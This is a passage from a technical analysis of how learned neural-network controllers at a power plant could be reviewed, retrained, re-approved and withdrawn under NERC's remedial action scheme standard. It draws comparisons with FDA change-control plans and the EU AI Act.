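The most literal equivalent of the table is the approved network file. An engineer can run the approved copy on the recorded readings and check whether it chooses the same action. A mismatch would point to a hardware fault, an incomplete record or the wrong software version. A match doesn't show that the action was right, because the approved copy contains all of the network's mistakes. Tripping all four units with both lines healthy could therefore count as operating "as designed".

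The reward comes closer to what the designer intended. The table below shows how four possible responses score under the plant's original reward, which subtracts 20 points for each second of overload. The scores use the flow at the end of each second and two values of the discount factor γ.

| Response to losing line A at 720 MW | Time until line B is at 500 MW or less | Final output | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 0.99 |
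|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip unit 1, ramp unit 2 down (actual) | 4 seconds | 500 MW | −4 | 441 |
| Trip unit 1, ramp the other three down | 1.3 seconds | 500 MW | 30 | 480 |
| Ramp all four down | 5.5 seconds | 500 MW | −27 | 407 |
| Trip units 1 and 2, ramp the other two up | At once | 400 MW | 40 | 400 |

At γ = 0.9, the actual response scores far worse than tripping two units. At γ = 0.99, which gives later seconds more weight, it scores better than tripping two units. The plant and line B are the same in both columns. A developer may well have picked γ because it made training work, without considering how long line B can withstand an overload, so the reward is a poor test of whether the response was right.

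The operating envelope can show that the controller was allowed to act at 720 MW with fresh readings. But it doesn't specify which action to take, and doing nothing would also have been inside the envelope.

Another candidate is a reference optimiser, a program that searches without a time limit for the best response to the recorded state. With γ = 0.99, it would select tripping unit 1 and ramping the other three, which ends the overload sooner and keeps the same output. That suggestion is useful to the developer, but an action can be acceptable without being the best. Someone also has to define "best" for the optimiser.

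Experts can notice things that nobody included in the reward. If unit 1 takes twelve hours to restart and unit 4 takes one, an operator will ask why the controller didn't trip unit 4. The designer never asked the controller to consider restart time, so the fair remedy is to add it to the requirements. Experts who know how an event ended may also be too hard on a reasonable choice that turned out badly. The owner can reduce this problem by showing them the readings and asking what they would have done, and only then revealing the controller's action.

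The written requirements are the best of these standards, provided the coordinator approved them along with the network. An owner who wrote them after the event could fit them to whatever the controller had done. The response would be "as designed" if the controller was inside its envelope, its output matched the approved copy's, and the result met every requirement. The plant's response meets all three conditions.

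### Replaying the event

Replaying a recorded event in simulation with the same software version can help answer the triggering question. An engineer first runs the network on the recorded readings and confirms that it trips unit 1 again. The engineer then changes the line readings to show both lines in service with 360 MW each, keeps the voltage dip, and reruns the network. If it still trips the unit, the dip alone was enough to cause the trip, and the trigger was not appropriate even though the trip helped.

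This works only if the owner has kept the right records for each decision:

- every reading as the controller received it, with the times of measurement and arrival;
- the digital fingerprint of the network and the version of any guard;
- anything the controller remembered from earlier seconds, and the random seed if it chooses among actions at random;
- the score of each of the 256 actions, the action ordered, and what the guard and breakers then did.

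A random seed is the starting number from which software generates a sequence of random choices. Without the seed, a replay can show only how probable the recorded action was.

Arrival times are easy to overlook. If a late reading for line B led the controller to trip an extra unit, but the log recorded only when the flow was measured, the replay would give the network the correct flow on time. The extra trip wouldn't recur, and the engineers might wrongly blame the hardware.

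The records are small enough to store. At four bytes each, 200 readings and 256 scores a second come to about 58 GB a year, and time stamps would add a modest multiple of that. PRC-012-2 requires the owner to keep evidence of its R5 analyses since the last audit, but it does not list records like these, so the coordinator should ask for them before approval.

To compare the controller's action with alternatives, the engineer needs a model of the plant and the surrounding grid as well as the network and its inputs, because there is no record of how the grid would have responded to those alternatives. The engineer should first check that the model reproduces the real event, including the four seconds that line B took to reach 500 MW.

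Even then, a small error in the assumed ramp rate can change the result. In the table, ramping all four units takes 5.5 seconds and misses the five-second requirement. If the units could ramp at 11 MW a second instead of 10, the response would take exactly five seconds and pass without tripping anything. The engineer should therefore repeat the comparison over the plausible range of ramp rates and call an alternative better only if it is better across the whole range.

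### When an explanation names the wrong cause

Some software tries to explain a network's output by ranking the inputs that mattered most. A common method changes each reading slightly and measures how much the output moves. The ranking may accurately describe the network's sensitivity without identifying the cause of the action.

Let b be the flow on line B in hundreds of megawatts and u be the fall in a nearby voltage, in percent. Suppose the network trips a unit whenever this score is above 0.5:

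trip score = max(0, b − 5) − max(0, b − 6) + 0.01u

When line A fails, b is 7.2 and u is 3, so the score is 2.2 − 1.2 + 0.03 = 1.03. A small change in flow doesn't affect the score, because the two flow terms cancel, but a slightly larger voltage dip raises it. The ranking therefore puts the voltage first and gives the flow no importance.

Larger changes show that the overload, not the voltage dip, caused the trip. Without the dip, the score is 1.00 and the unit still trips. When both lines are healthy and line B carries 360 MW, the score is 0.03 and nothing trips. An owner who trusted the explanation would have tried to correct the network's response to voltage.

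Replacing one reading at a time with its normal value would give the right answer here, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose a network trips if line A's breaker contact shows an open line or if line A's flow reads zero. After a real failure, resetting either reading alone doesn't prevent the trip, so neither seems to matter, but resetting both does. A computer can quickly test all 19,900 pairs of the plant's 200 readings, but there are about 2.5 billion groups of five. Some of the altered states are also physically impossible, such as a healthy line that carries nothing, and the network's response to them may show little about the real event.

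An explanation of a controller's action can suggest a cause to test. An engineer can change the suspected cause by a realistic amount, replay the event and see whether the action changes. The explanation cannot show whether the action was correct, because the controller may respond to exactly the reading its designer intended and still trip too much generation or load.

### How often do schemes operate?

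There seems to be no published total of remedial action scheme operations or misoperations in North America. This may be because owners report only deficient operations under PRC-012-2, and because NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the standard for relay errors, excludes these schemes. Some of the data must exist, because the rules in ERCOT's *ROS Report* (2020) require documentation of every scheme misoperation and its corrective actions to be sent to ERCOT and NERC's regional body.

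The nearest figures are for ordinary protection systems in the West. WECC's *Indicator Dashbard Report Q3 2025* gives 41 misoperations in 1,208 operations (3.4%), and WECC's *Indicator Dashbard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 in 1,223 (4.3%). WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) gives a rate of 4.55% for 2024 and lists incorrect settings as the leading cause, at 41%. These rates don't apply to remedial action schemes, but they show that equipment with readable settings also misoperates fairly often.

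The learned plant controller would produce far more operations than this. It makes 86,400 decisions a day. If one in 20 adjusts a unit, it would make 4,320 adjustments a day, and in seven hours it would exceed WECC's fourth-quarter count of all protection operations. NERC expects owners to analyse every operation of a scheme, and the definition of a scheme lists adjusting generation as a corrective action. At one hour per analysis, one day's adjustments would take one engineer more than two years.

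A misoperation rate would also mean little for such a controller. Suppose it makes 1.6 million adjustments and four trips in a year, and two of the trips are wrong. Its error rate is about one in 800,000 over all actions but one in two for trips, so the owner should count trips separately.

### Choosing which actions to analyse

*NERC Petition for PRC-004-WECC-2 Retirement (RD18-3-000)* (NERC and WECC, 2018) describes an older western rule that split the review of scheme operations into two stages. System operators had to check each operation for apparent misoperations within 24 hours. Protection staff then had 20 business days to analyse all the operations, including those that had looked correct.

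For the learned controller, software could do the first stage by checking every decision against the written requirements. People would then study a selection of those decisions. The table compares four selection rules on four kinds of error at the plant. In the oscillation, the plant's output rises or falls by 40 MW every second.

| Events selected for full analysis | False trip | One-minute oscillation | No action after a line failure | Frequent, slightly wasteful ramps |
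|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trip and every guard intervention | Found | Missed | Missed unless a guard acts | Missed |
| Any minute with over 500 MW of total movement | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Every line failure and every overload | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| 20 adjustments a day, chosen at random | Missed | Probably missed | Missed | Found in time |

No single rule finds every problem, so the owner needs all four. A limit on the size of single actions is not enough. In the oscillation, each change is only 40 MW, but the changes add up to 2,400 MW of movement in a minute.

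The random sample would cover 7,300 adjustments a year. If one adjustment in 1,000 is wasteful, a year's sample will almost certainly include at least one. If it includes none, the owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 2,400. But an error that occurs once in a million adjustments would happen once or twice a year, and the sample would have only about a one in 200 chance of including each case.

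A separate monitor is needed to detect when the controller fails to act, because a controller that misses an overload won't report it. The monitor should record every line failure, every flow above 500 MW and every moment when the written table would have tripped a unit, then check what the controller did. It also needs its own meters, because if both systems relied on the same stuck meter for line B, both would miss the overload.

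When a guard hands control from the network to the written table and the table relieves line B, the owner might compare this with one redundant scheme operating when another fails, which Henneberg and Erwin do not count as an incorrect operation. The coordinator might then never learn of the network's mistake. As a condition of approval, the coordinator should require the owner to report these interventions, because they are among the best evidence of how the network fails.

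### When the repair is retraining

After an analysis finds a deficiency and the owner reports it, the owner has six full calendar months under R6 to submit a corrective action plan. NERC defines this plan as a list of actions, with a timetable, "to remedy a specific problem". Under R7, the owner must carry out the plan and tell the coordinator about any changes and when the work is complete. R7 sets no completion date, because the plan includes the timetable.

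Six months is too long to leave a faulty network in control, because a frozen network may repeat its mistake whenever it receives similar readings. The old western rule addressed this risk by requiring an owner to take a scheme out of service within 22 hours of identifying a false operation. A scheme that had failed to act could stay in service if the owner repaired it within 20 days. The rule followed two disturbances in July 1996 that began on the same line and involved misoperations of the same element within 24 hours.

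NERC and WECC asked FERC to retire that rule because they considered the continent-wide standards sufficient. PRC-012-2 has no equivalent deadline, but NERC notes that the coordinator or transmission operator may need to restrict operations until the owner fixes a deficiency. At the plant, the obvious restriction is to disconnect the network and return control to the written table.

If the table had a wrong entry, the "specific problem" would be that entry, but a network's mistake has no such clear boundary. Suppose the network trips a unit during a 3% voltage dip with both lines healthy. Training on that one recording might correct the response at 3% and leave the same mistake at 4%. The engineers should first replay the event with many different voltages and flows to find where the network trips wrongly. The plan can then name the whole range, and the reviewer can test the retrained network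 on fresh cases from it.

The owner also has to look for new mistakes. One way is to run the old and new networks on a full year of recorded readings and list every second in which they disagree. At 10,000 decisions a second, the run takes less than an hour. If the networks disagree 0.1% of the time, the list has about 31,500 entries. Engineers can group these by type and start with the cases where only the new network trips a unit. A year of records contains few line failures, so the owner also has to repeat the simulated failure tests.

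Sometimes it is better to change the guard than to retrain the controller. For example, the breaker-contact guard would stop false trips during voltage dips.

If the owner chooses retraining, nobody can know in advance how many attempts it will take. The timetable should allow for any new approval the retrained network needs and set a deadline for a version to pass. If none has passed by then, the owner should abandon the network and keep the written table.

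## When must a retrained controller, or an unchanged one on a changed grid, be approved again?

PRC-012-2 has separate rules for changes to a scheme and changes to the grid. An owner who makes a functional modification to a scheme needs a new review before putting it back into service. If the scheme stays the same, the Planning Coordinator re-evaluates it at least once every five full calendar years, because the grid changes around it. For a learned controller, the review rule is hard to combine with frequent retraining, and five years is too long between evaluations.

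### What counts as a functional modification

NERC gives examples of changes that are and are not functional modifications. Lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW is not a functional modification if nothing else in the scheme changes, and neither is raising a load-shedding trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps. Replacing an old relay with a modern one is also not a functional modification if the new relay performs only the same functions, but using it to add logic would be.

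Another of NERC's examples closely resembles the four-unit plant. Two lines connect a group of generators to a load centre, and a scheme cuts generation if either line fails. Later, someone taps one of the lines to serve more load, so the scheme has three lines to monitor. It needs two more status inputs and new logic to identify which line is out. These changes are a functional modification even if the required cut in generation stays the same.

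By analogy, the plant's owner could move the approved network file to a new processor without a review if the outputs and their timing stay the same. Adding a 201st measurement would change the conditions the scheme monitors. New weights change the scheme's logic, so retraining appears to require a review even if the owner changes nothing else.

Retraining a network to correct one response may change others, and nobody can say in advance which ones. A coordinator should therefore not let an owner exempt retraining as a correction of errors in existing logic. NERC allows coordinators to review only the modification, but after retraining, the coordinator has to review the whole network as if it were new.

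### Why a weight is not a setting

Lowering the written scheme's arming level from 500 to 450 MW changes none of the table's twenty cells, because the plant's output moves in steps of 200 MW. If the units could ramp, the change would affect only outputs between 450 and 500 MW. An engineer can state exactly where the scheme's behaviour will differ.

The small network from the discussion of formal proof shows what can happen with weights. It trips a unit when this score is above zero, where s is the plant's output in hundreds of megawatts:

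trip score = max(0, s − 4) − max(0, s − 6) − 3

As first trained, the network never trips a unit while both lines are in service. Suppose the owner retrains it on data from a month in which output stayed below 600 MW, and training multiplies the first term by 1.4. The score at 600 MW is now −0.2, so the network still takes no action at any output that occurred that month. But at 800 MW the score is 5.6 − 2 − 3 = 0.6. The network now trips a unit whenever output exceeds 650 MW, even with both lines in service.

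Changing one weight caused a false trip at outputs that the new data did not include. The plant's real network has about 183,000 parameters, and retraining may change all of them.

### Evidence that updates lose correct behaviour

In research on model updates, a negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured these flips in language models. On one programming test, the old versions each solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions each failed 10 to 17 of those. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of the problems that the old version had solved. Random variation doesn't explain the losses, because the models always chose the most probable next piece of text.

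Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's output, but no single sign worked best across all tasks and updates. A reviewer therefore shouldn't expect a confidence score to show which of a network's responses need rechecking.

An average can hide these losses completely:

change in failure rate = share newly wrong − share newly right

*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that have the same net effect, but one introduces errors in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten. At the plant, suppose the old network mishandles ten of 10,000 simulated line failures. Version A fixes five of them and breaks nothing. Version B fixes nine but mishandles four that the old network handled correctly. Each version mishandles five line failures in total, but four of version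 B's errors are new, so nobody found them in the previous review or in years of operation.

The most relevant evidence from power systems comes from *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (Ezeakunne, Tabarez and colleagues, 2026), which trained a neural network to predict voltages and generator output on 12 test grids and then adapted it to another grid with 1,354 nodes. After further training on the new grid alone, the network had learned that grid but become useless on the original 12, where its average error in generators' active power grew to about 19 times the full range of the true values.

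They largely prevented this by mixing old examples into the new training data and adding a penalty for changing important weights:

penalty = λ Σ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

Here θⱼ* is a weight's value before retraining, θⱼ is its new value, Fⱼ measures its importance on the old grids, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the average errors on the old grids rose by less than two percentage points. Performance on the new grid was slightly worse, with a voltage error of 1.90% instead of 1.44%.

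A new grid is a much larger change than another month of readings from the same plant, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on a retrained grid controller. But smaller changes can also make a learned system worse. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports some forgetting even when the kind of data stays the same. In *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a system that kept learning in operation deteriorated as conditions alternated between normal and disrupted. A controller that learns from calm months and then from storms could have the same problem.

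### Twelve versions a year

Suppose the plant's owner retrains the network every month and each review takes the full four months. Four versions would be under review at any time, and each would be out of date before it entered service. FERC (2017) allowed an average of 16 engineer-hours for a Reliability Coordinator's response under the review requirement in its paperwork estimate for PRC-012-2. At that rate, twelve versions a year would take 192 hours, not counting the extra work of testing a neural network.

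The simplest answer is to freeze the network and retrain it only when there is evidence that it needs retraining. This is probably the best choice for the plant, because the ratings of lines A and B don't change every month and the written table can take over if the network becomes unsuitable.

If an owner has a better reason to retrain often, it could test each new version against the previous one on the same simulated line failures. The reviewer would count the negative flips, which are cases the previous version handled and the new one does not. As with the failure tests, 2,995 independent cases without a negative flip would support a loss rate below one in 1,000.

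But small losses can add up. Twelve versions in a year could each lose just under 0.1% of cases, nearly 1.2% in total, and every comparison might still look acceptable. The reviewer should also compare each version with the one that last passed a full review. The new version must still meet the original limit on failures, since it could match a predecessor that fails too often.

Developers can try to limit the flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that capped the negative flip rate, then in practice replaced the cap with a softer training term. Other methods keep the old model and choose between it and the new one case by case. At the plant, the coordinator would also have to review the software that made this choice, and Sheng and Lu's results suggest that this software would be hard to design well.

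### Approving the change procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices seek approval for future changes along with the device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. The plan has three parts, which FDA calls the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. For the plant, they might contain the following:

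- Description of modifications: the owner may install new weights, at most once a quarter. The 200 inputs, the reward, the available actions and the guard stay the same.
- Modification protocol: the training data must include all earlier simulated failures. The new version must pass a fresh proof that it trips nothing while both lines are healthy, a new batch of random tests, the comparison with earlier versions and a hardware check. If it fails anything, the old version stays in service.
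- Impact assessment: the owner shows what the worst possible version could do within the guard's limits, and how it could affect nearby schemes.

According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of modifications that are specific enough for the maker to verify and validate. "Retrain when useful" would be too vague. An authorised plan covers only changes that the maker carries out exactly as the plan prescribes. A deviation needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

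Even a precise plan limits only how the owner retrains the network, and the network could still learn something unsafe. The plan's value therefore depends on the tests and the guard. A medical device maker can often test a new version on real patient records with known diagnoses. The plant has only two real line failures a year, so it must rely on simulated ones. A coordinator should therefore approve such a plan only if the grid could survive the worst version the guard would permit.

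PRC-012-2 requires a review of any functional modification, but it lets the owner and coordinator agree on a schedule other than the usual four months. They could agree that the coordinator will check any version made under the plan within a week, using test cases withheld from the developer. At ten seconds each, 3,690 tests would take about ten hours on one computer. Every version would still get an outside decision, and NERC would not have to amend the standard.

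### The EU's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

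The plant's quarterly retraining could therefore avoid a new assessment in Europe, while new weights would still count as a change of logic in North America. The European rule suits frequent updates better, but it relies more on the provider's judgement because the Act lets providers do their own conformity assessment for most critical infrastructure uses. A rule that exempts planned changes is safer when an independent body approves the plan, as the FDA does.

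An owner who substantially modifies a supplier's system can also become its provider under the Act and take on the provider's duties. This could apply to a plant owner who retrains a purchased network outside the supplier's plan.

The rule on substantial modification covers changes to the AI system, so a new transmission line near the plant wouldn't trigger it. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems in use, but it has no equivalent of the study the Planning Coordinator must do every five years.

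### The same network after the grid has changed

A written scheme can become unsuitable even if nobody modifies it. In one of NERC's examples, a scheme trips a fixed set of customers, whose demand grows over the years until a false trip sheds too much load. A planner can detect this by adding up those customers' current demand. With a learned controller, the planner also has to check whether the controller's choice of action has changed.

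Suppose new equipment near the plant changes how the plant's output divides between the two lines, from equal shares to 60% on line A and 40% on line B. At 800 MW, line A now carries 480 MW and line B carries 320 MW, both within their ratings. In training, neither line carried more than 400 MW unless the other was out, so the learned controller may respond to 480 MW on line A as if line B had failed, and trip a unit. The written scheme reads breaker contacts, so the new division of flows cannot cause that mistake.

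Published results differ on how much a grid change matters. Ezeakunne and colleagues' network had a voltage error of about 13% on the 1,354-node grid before they adapted it to that grid, and its voltage predictions were worse than guessing the average. But networks they trained on cases with up to two line or transformer outages remained accurate when tested on such outages.

*Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) reports only modest losses when trained battery controllers ran on rearranged local networks. In most cases, average accuracy stayed close to its original level of 75% on a 34-node network and 55% on a 69-node one. Some of these controllers received an updated map of the connections, which the plant's network does not have. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026)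 warns that abrupt changes in layout or operating conditions may invalidate what its controller has learned. Together, the papers suggest that the kind of change matters more than the time since training.

### Is five years defensible?

NERC chose five years because three other standards use similar intervals, not because anyone had measured how quickly schemes become outdated. The interval is reasonable for a short table whose assumptions a planner can list. For the learned plant controller, two relevant grid changes a year would mean ten changes between evaluations, and a change at a random time would go unstudied for two and a half years on average.

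NERC allows an evaluation before the five-year deadline if the grid's layout or operating conditions change materially, but doesn't require one. Under its notes, the five years for a newly approved or functionally modified scheme run from the date of approval. On a literal reading, an owner who had a retrained network approved every year could postpone the Planning Coordinator's evaluation indefinitely. Planning Coordinators should instead count the five years from the last full evaluation.

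They should also agree on triggers for an earlier one. For the plant, these might be:

| What has changed | What the owner measures | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Grid layout | Line A's share of the plant's output when both lines are in service | The share leaves the range in the training data |
| Nearby inverter-based generation | Capacity added since training | 80 MW, or a tenth of the plant's output |
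| Readings | Share of armed time in which the detector finds them unfamiliar | 3% over a month, compared with 1% in training |
| Response of the grid | The simulator's error in predicting the next second | Twice the error at the time of approval |

Inverter-based generation includes solar farms, batteries and most modern wind farms, which connect to the grid through power electronics. Software largely determines how these plants respond to a disturbance, so voltages near them may behave differently after a line failure than they did in the controller's training. Ezeakunne and colleagues note that large amounts of such generation bring faster fluctuations and push grids closer to their limits.

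The 80 MW figure is only a starting point. The developer could find a better one by adding inverter-based generation to the simulator in small steps until the network first breaks a requirement, then setting the trigger at half the amount added.

The trigger for unfamiliar readings needs protection against false alarms. The plant is armed for about 36 hours a month, so 3% is only 66 minutes, and a single storm could produce that many minutes of unfamiliar readings. The rule could also require unfamiliar readings on at least five separate days.

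Prediction errors can reveal changes that the readings alone do not. If a nearby generator's new settings make voltages recover more slowly, every reading may stay within its usual range while the simulator's predictions get worse. In *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026), a baseline forecaster's error rose from 0.041 in its initial period to 0.142 in later testing, which the paper attributes to a changing relationship between inputs and outputs. That forecaster would have set off the "twice the error" trigger well before testing ended.

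A trigger should start an evaluation without automatically requiring a new approval. The Planning Coordinator would update the grid model and rerun the test batch on the same frozen network. For a planned line, this should happen before the line enters service. If the network passes, the owner can keep using it. If it fails, the written table should take control until the coordinator has approved a retrained version. FERC estimated that a Planning Coordinator's response under the five-year requirement would take an average of 16 engineer-hours. Even if evaluating a learned controller took several times as long, the workload would be a weak reason to wait five years.

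### Updates that the owner does not know about

A supplier may change the software without telling the owner. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's model update can alter an AI tool's behaviour without changing the baseline that the utility keeps under CIP-010, NERC's standard for managing configuration changes. The utility may therefore never review the update. The article's other examples include a supplier turning on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years earlier.

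NERC's notes already include questions for owners about how they install firmware upgrades on devices that also do jobs outside the scheme, and how they account for the scheme when they do. A coordinator could ask the same about updates to a network's weights. The plant's controller should accept no remote updates, and the guard should check the network's digital fingerprint at every start. If the fingerprint doesn't match the approved one, the table should stay in control.

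The fingerprint should cover the whole software package, because a fingerprint of the weights alone would miss some changes. For example, if the supplier updates the program that prepares the readings so that it averages line flows over five seconds instead of one, the weights stay the same but the network responds late to a line failure. After any update, the owner should also run a fixed set of recorded raw signals through the package and compare the actions with those of the approved version.

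Outside data services are harder to control. If a model sets the arming level from a weather forecast, the forecaster may replace its own model without changing anything at the plant. The owner can require advance notice of such replacements in the contract and compare the forecasts with local measurements.

### Withdrawing a controller

An owner also needs approval to retire a scheme. The owner submits a shorter information package than for a new scheme, giving the scheme's location, a summary of the studies behind the decision and the expected retirement date. The coordinator checks that the owner has adequately justified why the grid no longer needs the scheme.

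This process suits a planned retirement, such as when a third line makes the plant's scheme unnecessary, but it is too slow for a network that starts making dangerous mistakes, which the owner has to disconnect at once. The coordinator should therefore approve the written table from the start as a complete mode of operation, so that the owner can switch to it without changing the approved design. Without this table, the plant has to keep its output at or below 500 MW until a replacement is ready.

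Retiring a controller can also affect other learned controllers. If a neighbouring plant's controller was trained in a simulator that included the one being retired, its developer may have to test it again with that one removed. The Reliability Coordinator should look for such dependencies before it approves the retirement date.
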